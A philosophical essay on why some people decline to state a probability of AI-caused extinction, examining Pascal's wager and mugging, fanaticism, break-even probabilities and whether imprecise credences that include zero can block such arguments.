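# Refusing to state a probability of AI extinction in order to avoid Pascal's-mugging arguments

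## The argument that silence is meant to stop

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty, and became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the practice, estimates range from 0 percent for the investor Marc Andreessen to 95 percent or more for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for two decades. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gives 10 to 20 percent. Surveyed AI researchers average about 14 percent. One contributor to the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that people use the term for AI takeover, human extinction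 and the loss of all future value, which may differ a good deal in probability.

Some people decline to give a probability of AI extinction. Suppose an interviewer asks a scientist for her P(doom). She doesn't want to say zero, because she can't rule extinction out. But if she says the chance is above zero, she expects the interviewer to argue that extinction is so great a loss that even a slight chance of it, multiplied by the size of the loss, outweighs anything else she cares about. So she says she doesn't put a number on it.

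We need to understand how the argument she fears works before we can judge whether her silence is a coherent defence against it, and whether she already acts on a probability she won't state. The argument is much older than AI.

### From the wager to the mugging

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson illustrate this in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50 and refusing it has an expected value of zero, so someone who chooses by expected value takes the bet.

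Pascal's wager applies the same rule to religion. Blaise Pascal argued that any positive credence in God makes belief rational, because the reward is infinite. The version set out by Hájek and Jackson has three premises: wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, while every other outcome has a finite value; rationality requires a credence p in God's existence that is above zero; and rationality requires choosing the option with the highest expected value. The expected value of wagering for God is then p × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite however small p is. The argument therefore applies equally to someone who thinks God's existence wildly improbable and someone who thinks it an even bet.

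If any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, then tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is worth just as much as wagering for God outright. This is a problem for Pascal's wager, but Hájek and Jackson point out that the argument doesn't need an infinite reward. Pascal has a finite number of readers, so there is a smallest positive credence in God among them, and a large enough finite reward would make wagering worthwhile even for a reader with that credence.

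In Pascal's mugging, a very small probability of a vast but finite payoff outweighs a sure but modest cost. Yudkowsky (2007) described and named the original case in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are shorthand for writing very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

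Yudkowsky was worried about how a machine would reason if it set its probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal rule that halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Describing magic powers takes a long program, so the mugger's threat starts out very improbable. But describing the number 3^^^^3 takes only a short program, so the mugger can enlarge the stakes enormously while barely lowering the threat's probability. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and he offered no solution.

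*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the case as a dialogue with numbers small enough to work through. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow, then raises the offer to ten times the money, and then to 2,000 times. Pascal refuses. He thinks the probability that the man returns with 100 livres is perhaps 1 in 1,000, but the probability that he returns with 20,000 is much lower, so the bigger promise does not tempt him. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks "how low a probability exactly?" Pascal settles on 1 in 10 quadrillion (1 in 10^16) that the man has such powers and will keep whatever promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. After Pascal has stated his probability, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra days of happy life.

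A 1 in 10^16 chance of 10^18 happy days has an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he expects to gain 99 by handing it over, and he does. He cannot object to the reasoning, because he has already told the mugger that two thousand happy days are twice as good as one thousand, without any upper limit, and that he neither dislikes risk nor discounts the future.

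Philosophers call the general view behind this result fanaticism. On this view, for any sure finite good and any positive probability, that probability of winning some large enough finite prize is better than the sure good. Hájek and Jackson give the example of choosing between a donation that would certainly save 1,000 people from malaria and a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion people. The second option saves 100,000 people in expectation. Anyone who maximises expected value and recognises no upper limit to value is a fanatic in this technical sense, because however low the probability, a large enough prize makes up for it.

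### Pascal tries keeping quiet

Bostrom's mugger wins partly because Pascal first commits himself to a probability that covers any promise, and the mugger then picks a promise large enough to beat it. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) restart the scene just before Pascal commits, but this time he expects the trick. He compares it to a contest over who can name the higher number, which the second player always wins, and he declines to give any odds until he hears the reward. The mugger concedes that this is fair.

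The mugger instead asks Pascal for a formula that gives a probability for every possible reward. Pascal supplies one in which the probability falls as fast as the reward grows. The mugger then introduces colleagues who are all silently making the same promise, and whose number doubles with each extra day promised, so the expected value grows without limit. When Pascal offers a steeper formula, the mugger objects that Pascal made it up only to keep his wallet. Pascal says he wishes he had refused to give a formula at all. The mugger replies that refusing would also be ad hoc. He argues that a probability is just an assessment of how likely something is, and that anyone who withholds one because he dislikes what strangers may do with it should explain in what other cases he would do the same.

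The case of the interviewer and the scientist is nearly the same. The mugger's complaint is strong if she claims to have no view of the odds only when the stakes are high. It is weaker if she has a view and keeps it to herself, since people often withhold judgments from those who would misuse them. But then her silence only stops the interviewer from multiplying the probability by the stakes, and she can still do that herself.

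### The argument about AI, in premises

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) replaces the mugger's invented prize, which is easy to distrust, with the human future. The Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any one time, that allows for around ten quadrillion (10^16) future lives, a figure Balfour draws from research on existential risk. In the paper, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague. The stranger says a brewery that also makes vaccines could stop it if someone bought one more pint to help pay its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the pint's role one in a million, so the whole story has a probability of 1 in 10^15 and the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He protests that humanity will almost certainly (99 percent) die out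 from some other cause within the billion years. That lowers the figure to a tenth of a life, but he still buys the pint.

The argument also extends to everyday choices, since any action might slightly affect human survival. Even the choice between two grocery shops might matter, because the road to one carries a slightly higher risk of a collision with a diplomat who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal answers that he could tell such a story about either shop. The mugger agrees, but says that Pascal could ignore the two risks only if they were exactly equal, and nothing guarantees that they are. In its extreme form, the fear behind the scientist's refusal is that if she grants one small probability, the risk of extinction will govern even where she shops.

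Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. The probability that AI causes human extinction is above zero.
2. The loss would be astronomically large.
3. People should choose the option with the highest expected value.
4. Some available precaution lowers the probability of extinction by more than a negligible amount.

Therefore the precaution outweighs the ordinary goods that it costs.

Someone who answers yes to "Above zero, then?" grants only premise 1. The usual reason for granting it is regularity, the proposed rule that only impossible claims may receive probability zero. Premise 1 alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because a risk that nobody can reduce gives no reason to spend anything on reducing it. Premise 4 deserves much more attention than it gets in these exchanges.

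Some defenders of the argument do supply a probability. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who suggest a credence of at least 1 in 100,000 that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, the spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 a life. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, it saves a hundred lives per dollar. The spending is comparable to other ways of saving people at the first rate, but at the second it makes nearly every other use of money look like a waste. The difference between the two rates comes entirely from premise 2.

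Thorstad himself criticizes this way of arguing. He accuses some longtermists, who think the best thing people can do now is to improve the very long-term future, of defending doubtful claims simply by giving them a "nontrivial" probability and pointing to the high stakes. One of them, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, had written that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes establishes high stakes in expectation. Yetter-Chappell replied that he was explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were illustrations for readers who find them plausible. He is right about the arithmetic. But the arithmetic can't determine whether a given claim deserves 1 percent or a billionth of that, and Thorstad is right to ask for evidence about that.

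### Where the possible answers strike

Answering "zero" denies premise 1 and blocks the argument, since zero times any finite loss is zero. The Cosmos Institute goes too far in calling Andreessen's 0 percent a logical impossibility because nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never arisen. Regularity, the rule that every possible event has a probability above zero, is disputed. Hájek and Jackson mention a standard exception: the probability that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is zero, although it could happen. But that zero comes from dividing time into infinitely many instants, so it doesn't help someone who wants to assign zero to AI extinction. She would need to be about as sure of human survival as of anything she knows.

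A speaker who answers "no number" neither accepts nor rejects premise 1, and she could be in quite different states of mind. She may have an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a set or interval of probabilities instead of one number. If the interval includes zero, the argument may fail. She may have a probability gap, meaning she assigns the claim no probability at all, not even an imprecise one. In that case, as Hájek and Jackson say of the wager, the calculation cannot begin, because p has no value. Or she may have an ordinary credence that she would rather not announce, in which case she still privately accepts the same premises.

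Someone can dispute premise 2 by arguing that the stakes are smaller. Balfour's Pascal tries this when he says that humanity will die out anyway. Much of the dispute between Thorstad and the longtermists is about the same point, and concerns the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall steeply and stay low for a very long time. Without such a drop, humanity would probably not last the billion years even if it survived AI. This reply can shrink the estimate by many orders of magnitude, but not easily below the 8 billion people already alive.

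"That is not how to decide" rejects premise 3. Someone who rejects that premise can state any probability, provided she can defend another decision rule, such as one that ignores sufficiently small chances.

Someone who gives the remaining answer, "tiny", accepts premise 1 but has reason to doubt premise 4, because no precaution can lower a probability by more than its full amount. Thorstad says he would happily go below 1 in 10^100 for some strong claims about the distant future. He notes that most such claims must have very low probabilities, since they compete with one another and cannot all be true. It is far from obvious that AI extinction is that improbable; *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety give figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent. Anyone who does answer "tiny" still needs to know how low the probability must be for the argument to fail.

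### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of extinction, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of a precaution, measured in the same unit as L. Assume that the precaution removes the whole risk. The expected loss is p × L without the precaution and a certain C with it. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L, the break-even probability.

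A dollar game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* has the same structure, with a prize in place of a loss. A player pays $1 for an equal chance of getting back $2 or nothing. The break-even probability and the actual probability are both 1/2, so she may play or not. If the prize is $3, the break-even probability drops to 1/3, so she should play.

Suppose a precaution does as much harm as the loss of 8 million lives, perhaps by delaying medical advances that AI would have brought. The figure is invented for illustration.

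| Lives at stake | Break-even if the precaution removes the whole risk | Break-even if it removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10^16 (future lives) | 8 in 10 billion | 8 in 1 billion |

Someone who puts the probability of AI extinction at one in a million should reject this precaution if only the living count, but accept it if the 10^16 future lives also count. The last column does not assume that the precaution works completely. In general, a precaution passes the test only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than C/L, so one that does nothing fails however high p is.

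In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben (2020) asks how high the probability of AI destroying humanity must be to outweigh the benefits. As Hájek and Jackson summarise his Pascalian answer, the chance of an infinite loss is enough to make the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits. If L is infinite, the threshold C/L is zero and any positive probability exceeds it. An answer of "above zero" comes close to settling the matter only in that case. If the loss is finite, the threshold is above zero, and a low probability can be a complete reply. Someone who sincerely says "one in a trillion" has rejected the example precaution, even with 10^16 lives at stake.

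The interviewer can try to raise L by proposing a larger future population. A blogger whom Thorstad quotes starts from an estimate of 10^52 future people, gives it a 0.01 percent chance of being right, and still gets 10^48 people in expectation. At those stakes, the break-even probability for the same precaution is 8 in 10^42. So the scientist can reasonably suspect that the interviewer will answer any probability she names with larger stakes. But the larger population needs a probability of its own, and she can dispute the 0.01 percent if the interviewer uses it.

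If she gives no number, she still has to support the precaution or oppose it. Suppose she opposes it, even though it would remove the whole risk to 8 billion lives. By expected value, her choice is reasonable only if her credence in extinction is between zero and 0.1 percent. That range is her implied credence, whatever she told the interviewer.

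## Who gives this reason, and what other reasons for silence there are

The scientist in the example refuses because she fears what the interviewer could do with her number. Very few people give this reason in public. The clearest statement of it is *Pascal's Mugging and abandoning credences*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people working out how to do the most good. The questioner asks what stops people from giving up expected value calculations about extreme risks, such as a rogue AI system, "in order to avoid biting the bullet on Pascal's Mugging". The questioner also asks whether Bayesian epistemology, which treats rational beliefs as credences that obey the rules of probability, requires a credence in every claim and, if it does, whether people should reject it to avoid fanaticism.

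One reply reads "It does and we should." It is evidently by Vaden Masrani, a critic of this whole way of reasoning, since the writer links to a post on Masrani's blog as his own.

Even this questioner ends by giving a second reason, which is that nobody can rationally assign credences to the success of particular safety measures when so many unknown factors govern the outcome. This objection would apply even if the stakes were low.

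### Three motives and a test

People who won't give a P(doom) may think that any number would have no basis, or that listeners would misuse it, for example by mistaking a guess for a measurement. Or they may want to avoid the Pascalian expected-value argument, which can start once someone concedes any probability above zero.

The Pascalian motive is different from the worry about misuse, though it can look like a special case of it. A listener who misuses a number makes a mistake, but the interviewer whom the scientist fears may reason correctly from what she has granted. If she were silent only for lack of evidence, she could give a number once she had better evidence, and if she were worried only about careless listeners, she could give her number to careful ones. It matters which motive a speaker has, because only the Pascalian motive makes silence a defence against an argument.

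Asking whether the speaker would give a number if nobody could multiply it by astronomical stakes helps to tell these reasons apart. Someone whose only motive is to avoid Pascal's-mugging arguments would give one, so someone who would still refuse has another reason that is sufficient by itself, though they may also want to avoid those arguments.

### Numbers with nothing behind them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to stating the Pascalian motive in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which has a section headed "Beware Pascal's wager". But their main argument is about evidence. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a skeptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

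A forecaster can argue from past cases. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

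A forecaster can also base a probability on a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of the technical progress and governance that human extinction from AI depends on.

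The only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such estimates as feelings "dressed up as numbers", and they cite a forecasting tournament in which answers differed by a factor of 100 or more.

They use a thought experiment to argue that a track record would be a poor guide to whose judgment to trust. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for something with a one-in-a-million chance. The events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events differ only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average advantage over all events is on the order of 1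 in 10,000. Distinguishing so small an advantage from chance would take around a hundred million forecasts from each of them, or around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that a habit of overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice, because their result depends on spreading the probabilities evenly. Suppose F and G instead forecast a thousand independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. G's forecasts imply that about ten will happen. Almost certainly none will, and if G were right the chance of that would be about 1 in 23,000. A tester who can collect enough rare events can therefore show that G overestimates them. But those events would have to be of a different kind from AI extinction, and skill at forecasting them might not carry over to AI, so the lack of a reference class is still a problem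 for anyone who wants to rely on a track record.

The two authors object to basing public policy on probabilities of AI extinction, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They don't object to forecasting AI extinction as an academic activity, and they allow that it may help companies. They also accept probabilities for unique events in principle, and largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of them. They describe their own argument as empirical, so better evidence could in theory change their view.

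Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that probability estimates will be misused. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent.

They object that counting every possible future life as part of the loss from extinction would make existential risk everyone's top priority all the time, which reminds them of Pascal's wager. They add that the difficulty remains even if only billions of lives are at stake, since a 1 percent risk would still seem to justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development. They conclude that it is vital to know that no method supports the estimates.

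They use the Pascalian worry as a reason to inspect the number, and they say they are not asking forecasters to stop publishing in order to protect policymakers.

Their objection about evidence would still apply if nobody multiplied the probability of extinction by the stakes. It would be weaker if the stakes were lower, because they say a forecast needs less justification when the policy that depends on it is less drastic. They accept a forecast that gives AI a 96 percent chance of matching people on certain graduate exams before 2040. They don't say whether they would give a P(doom) in a conversation with no bearing on policy.

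### Numbers that nothing can correct

The Cosmos Institute objects to P(doom) for a different reason, which is that no observation could show an estimate to be wrong. It contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown that it was wrong. But a P(doom) of 30 percent is consistent with AI going well or catastrophically.

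Pascal's mugging comes up late, as something that makes this worse. The Institute says that even a vanishingly small P(doom) can dominate decisions, and it also rules out answering 0 percent. Anyone who accepts both claims, as the scientist does, has no safe number to give.

The Institute doesn't draw this conclusion or dismiss the risk. It wants researchers to work on claims that evidence could show to be false, such as a prediction that a particular training method will produce deceptive behavior.

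The test gives no clear result here. The Institute tolerates untestable probabilities in casual judgments and Super Bowl bets, but objects to them when they could redirect billions of dollars. It also says that people who treat P(doom) as a rough heuristic should stop using it in expected value calculations. Both remarks suggest that a number kept out of those calculations would do little harm. But the Institute also argues that a claim that can't be wrong about the world contains no information about it. On that view, stating a P(doom) would be pointless however people used it.

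### Rejecting credences altogether

Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments*, go much further. They follow Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. They think putting a number on a belief adds nothing to the reasons for it.

Chugg and Masrani both refused to give a P(doom) in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024), a debate with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who thinks that AI will probably end in disaster. Chugg said that his number would be a hunch that varied wildly from day to day, and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani said that he refuses on principle to put numbers on his beliefs, though he classed AI doom with the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. He replied "Numbers are meaningless" when Shapira asked whether the chance of humanity dying out or collapsing within a century, from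 any cause, was more than one in a million.

Masrani and Chugg object only to some uses of probability. Masrani took his doctorate in a laboratory that works on Bayesian machine learning, and at the time of the debate Chugg was studying for one in statistics and machine learning. They accept probabilities for asteroid impacts, polls and financial markets, where people have data or physical models. They object to expected value calculations that have neither. As Masrani describes it, someone multiplies made-up numbers together several times, adds up the results and acts on a total they could just as well have made up at the start.

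Masrani also said that numbers allow "fallacious comparisons between things that should not be compared". This objection is close to the Pascal's-mugging reason, because the argument for putting AI extinction ahead of ordinary causes depends on comparing the two on a single scale.

The debate includes something like the test. Shapira imagines a friend at a party who claims that a coin always lands in one particular sequence of heads and tails. Shapira would be about 97 percent sure that the coin was ordinary. Masrani and Chugg would happily bet against the friend, but they wouldn't state a probability, even though the example has no astronomical stakes to multiply it by. Chugg pointed out that Shapira had given reasons and then a number, while he and Masrani gave only the reasons.

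Chugg writes in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that he is skeptical even of ranges when there are no data, because he thinks his objections to a single number apply to both ends of a range. He asks whether Andrew Wiles could rationally have put a probability on proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and whether Wiles should have given up if he couldn't.

So the lack of a basis is enough to explain their silence, but they also have the Pascalian motive. Masrani's reply on the forum endorsed dropping credences to avoid fanaticism. Chugg, whose essay *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* builds on an earlier one by Masrani, wrote in his comments that he worries about what longtermism's logic could justify, and not particularly about how people practise it now.

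The wish to avoid fanaticism would be a weak reason on its own for rejecting credences, because an unacceptable conclusion shows that something in the argument is wrong, but not that the credence is at fault. Thorstad opposes much the same argument and keeps his credences, some of them extremely small. Masrani does try to give independent reasons. He says in *Re longtermism* that he has answered the standard arguments for having credences that obey the rules of probability. One is the Dutch book argument, which shows that someone whose credences break the rules can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. His case depends on those answers much more than on Pascal's mugging.

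### Silence from people who are worried

Someone who dislikes P(doom) need not think that the risk is low. Yudkowsky thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and he still wishes people would stop trading these numbers. The thread in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* gives five reasons:

- A useful estimate would depend on what people do about AI, and a single P(doom) leaves that out.
- Two people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI will develop.
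- The number is a rough translation of an intuition, and forcing an intuition into that form may damage it.
- Most people lack the elementary training in calibration, the skill of matching confidence to results, that they would need to state such a number meaningfully.
- People use the number as a badge of identity, rather like a star sign.

He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction.

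None of these five reasons involves multiplying a small probability by enormous stakes, even though Yudkowsky gave Pascal's mugging its name, and all of them would still apply if nobody did that multiplication. They also don't amount to a refusal to have credences. Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit by writing about humanity's chances in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). Yudkowsky replied that he had written about fighting for changes in the odds and had never tried to give an absolute number. Someone can think about whether an action improves the odds without stating them.

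The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda also declined to give an interviewer a number. He evidently had an answer, but said he wasn't particularly confident in it and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. He was probably not trying to avoid a Pascal's-mugging argument, because he defends expected value reasoning elsewhere. Replying to Chugg on the forum, he said that a grant to prevent nuclear war is worth making if the chance of war is 1 percent but not if it is 1 in 10^15, and that he needs probabilities to tell the difference.

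Casey Muratori, a video game programmer who teaches programming online, gave a different reason from the scientist's when Shapira asked him for a probability in *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*, a 2026 interview. Muratori said he couldn't give one without knowing what the leading AI companies were working on. If they showed him everything, he might arrive at a number, and it could be much higher or much lower than he would otherwise have guessed. He would also have to judge whether a nuclear war or some other disaster would halt AI research first.

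Muratori gives no number because he lacks the information, and he would still lack it if the stakes weren't astronomical. But he doesn't fear the expected-value argument. He asked what the point of a number would be, since he thinks even a 0.01 percent chance of annihilation is enough reason to act. Shapira, who is far more pessimistic about AI, objected that the size of the number matters a great deal, and that a one-in-a-million risk might be worth taking for large benefits. Muratori said that nobody should take that chance with all of humanity.

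Shapira warned Muratori that this was a slippery slope to Pascal's wager. Muratori denied it, saying that he had considered an actual technology, based on what he knows about it, and couldn't rule the catastrophe out. He distinguished this from an arbitrary possibility, such as a giant tortoise holding up the world.

That is a good reason to take AI more seriously than the tortoise, but not to treat a one-in-a-million chance like a 5 percent chance. Muratori has a better argument, because he also believes that caution about AI has essentially no downside, and a precaution with almost no downside is worth taking even if the danger is very unlikely. But that argument depends on the downside being small, and he goes beyond it when he says that only a probability of zero should make anyone comfortable.

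Muratori never stated a probability, yet he accepted the conclusion that the scientist hopes to avoid by not stating hers. He only had to grant that the chance is above zero, that the loss would be total, and that caution requires little sacrifice.

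## Holding a range of probabilities instead of one number

Muratori said that seeing inside the leading AI companies might move his number a long way up or down. Someone in his position may not have a single number to withhold. She might think the probability of AI extinction is between one in a million and 10 percent, and be unwilling to defend any value in that range over the others. She has an imprecise credence, and "I don't put a number on it" is an honest answer to the interviewer. But she does have a view of the odds, so we can ask whether a range protects her from the Pascalian argument where a single number wouldn't.

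### Why someone might hold a range

Most everyday judgments of probability are imprecise. Duncan notes in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* (2003) that hardly anyone gives a probability of 0.637 to getting the asking price for a house. An owner is more likely to think the chance is at least even, which is an interval from 1/2 to 1. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Most people would struggle to say even whether it is above or below a half.

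A range can also show how little evidence someone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. Someone who must give one number for the probability of heads will probably say 1/2 for both, although she has plenty of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. If she can use ranges, she can give exactly 1/2 for the first and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second.

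Someone with a precise probability should always be willing to take at least one side of a bet, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one, whereas someone with a range can decline both. For example, a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes extinction (ignoring the difficulty of collecting) is worth $10 at a probability of 10 percent and a hundredth of a cent at one in a million. Someone whose range covers both probabilities can reasonably refuse either to buy or to sell the ticket for $5. Adam Elga argues that rational credences must be sharp, because people with ranges can turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. Chandler disputes this argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

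Someone can have good reasons unrelated to Pascal's mugging for holding a range of probabilities. Whether the range also helps against the mugging depends largely on whether it includes zero.

### A range that includes zero

Hájek (2000), in *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager*, argued that some imprecise credences defeat the wager. His example is the "skeptical agnostic", whose probability for God's existence is an interval from zero to some number x. Duncan sets out the argument using an infinite reward and three finite values, f1, f2 and f3. A believer gets the infinite reward if God exists and f1 if not, while a non-believer gets f2 if God exists and f3 if not.

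Hájek considers each probability in the interval separately. At any probability above zero, belief has the higher expected utility, as in the original wager. At zero, the infinite reward adds nothing, because zero times infinity counts as zero here. Belief is then worth f1 and non-belief f3. If believers are at least as well off as non-believers in a world without God, belief is at least as good at zero too, and Pascal's conclusion follows. But if they are worse off, perhaps because they gave up pleasures for nothing, non-belief is better at zero. Belief is then better at some probabilities in the agnostic's interval but not at all of them, so rationality doesn't require her to believe.

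Pascal meant his argument to work for every probability that God exists except the strict atheist's zero. Hájek points out that different probabilities can represent the opinions of different people, or different ways of making one person's vague opinion precise. If a strict atheist is a problem for Pascal, so is someone whose vague opinion covers a range that includes zero.

This would give the scientist what she wants. Suppose her interval for the probability of AI extinction runs from zero to 10 percent. If the probability is zero, a precaution that would kill 8 million people saves nobody, however large a finite loss the interviewer proposes. Her range therefore always contains a probability at which refusing the precaution is better, yet she hasn't claimed that extinction is impossible.

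Duncan first replies that an interval that starts at zero is dogmatic. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a person's new probability for a claim is her old probability for it given what she has learned. A probability of zero stays at zero under this rule. Someone with an interval updates every probability in it, so an interval that starts at zero will always start at zero. Duncan isn't a believer, but he can imagine evidence that might change his mind, such as a booming voice from above followed by the parting of a sea in front of many witnesses, some with cameras, or a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, written in the sky. None of this would raise the skeptical agnostic's lower bound, so he thinks "dogmatic agnostic" would be a better name for her.

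The objection is at least as strong for AI. If the scientist, with her interval from zero to 10 percent, gets evidence that is a thousand times more likely if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't, her upper bound rises to about 99 percent, but her lower bound stays at zero. If she had started from one in a million instead of zero, her lower bound would have risen to about 0.1 percent, and a second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would have raised it to about 50 percent. Because her interval includes zero, it would still contain a probability that favours doing nothing after both pieces of evidence, which is strange given that she held a range because she lacked evidence.

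Hájek offers some defence of the interval. It might reflect what the agnostic is prepared to say, such as that the probability could be as low as zero and as high as x. Or it might reflect how she bets, if she would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if God exists but wouldn't sell it for less than $x. Duncan answers that this shows only that some people have such intervals, not that it is rational to have them. He adds that the agnostic would refuse to pay even a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists. This is a little too quick, since it assumes that her lower bound sets the most she will pay. On a more permissive view of how to choose with a range, she may buy the ticket or decline it. But it still looks wrong to say that she may reasonably decline that ticket at a penny.

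Neiva agrees with Duncan in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* and adds another problem. As the agnostic learns more, her interval might shrink towards a single value, but because its lower end always stays at zero, that value can only be zero. She has ruled out every other precise probability before investigating, and Neiva sees no good reason to do that.

### Regularity for ranges

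Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, agrees that the wager fails for someone whose probability interval includes zero, but gives three arguments that no rational person has such an interval for any contingent claim (one that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false). She concludes that replacing precise credences with imprecise ones doesn't change whether the wager succeeds for a rational person.

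Neiva bases her view on the requirement that every probability in a rational person's set must place a contingent claim strictly above a contradiction and strictly below a tautology (a claim that is true by logic alone, such as "it will rain or it won't"). Contradictions have probability zero, so a contingent claim must have a probability above zero. This requirement applies regularity to each probability in the range.

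Theists and atheists can both resist this in the case of God. As Hájek and Jackson note, philosophers of religion commonly think that God either exists necessarily or necessarily doesn't exist. If so, God's existence isn't contingent, and the requirement doesn't apply to it. AI extinction is plainly contingent, so this reply isn't available there.

Neiva doesn't think regularity should hold at every stage of an inquiry, because it conflicts with conditionalization. Someone who learns that a coin landed heads gives heads a probability of 1 and tails a probability of zero, even though the coin could have landed tails. Neiva accepts regularity only for a person's starting credences, at least where the number of possibilities is finite. That is enough here, because if the scientist started with a range above zero, conditionalization would bring part of it down to zero only if she learned something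 that ruled out AI extinction, and nobody has learned such a thing.

Together, these arguments make a good case that her range shouldn't include zero. I find Duncan's the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on a general rule about contingent claims.

### Choosing when the probabilities disagree

Duncan also has a reply for anyone who still thinks the interval may include zero, which is to question how Hájek gets from the interval to a choice. Besides going through the probabilities one at a time, Hájek considers comparing the two options' whole ranges of expected values. Under the rule he proposes for comparing ranges, one option is definitely better only if every value in its range is higher than every value in the other's.

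Duncan tests Hájek's rule on two free lottery tickets. Ticket A pays $3,000, and its chance of winning is known only to be between 0 and 2/3. Ticket B pays $5,997, and its chance is known only to be between 1/3 and 1. Ticket A's expected value is between $0 and $2,000, and ticket B's is between $1,999 and $5,997. The ranges overlap by a dollar, so the rule leaves the choice open, but surely anyone should take B.

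Duncan suggests borrowing the rules that decision theorists use when they have no probabilities at all, and applying them to expected values instead of outcomes:

- Under maximin, a person picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. B's lowest is $1,999 and A's is $0.
- Under minimax regret, she makes the most she could miss out on as small as possible. With B she could miss out on $1 in expectation, and with A on thousands.
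- Under the optimism-pessimism rule, she takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest expected values. B wins because both of its values are higher.

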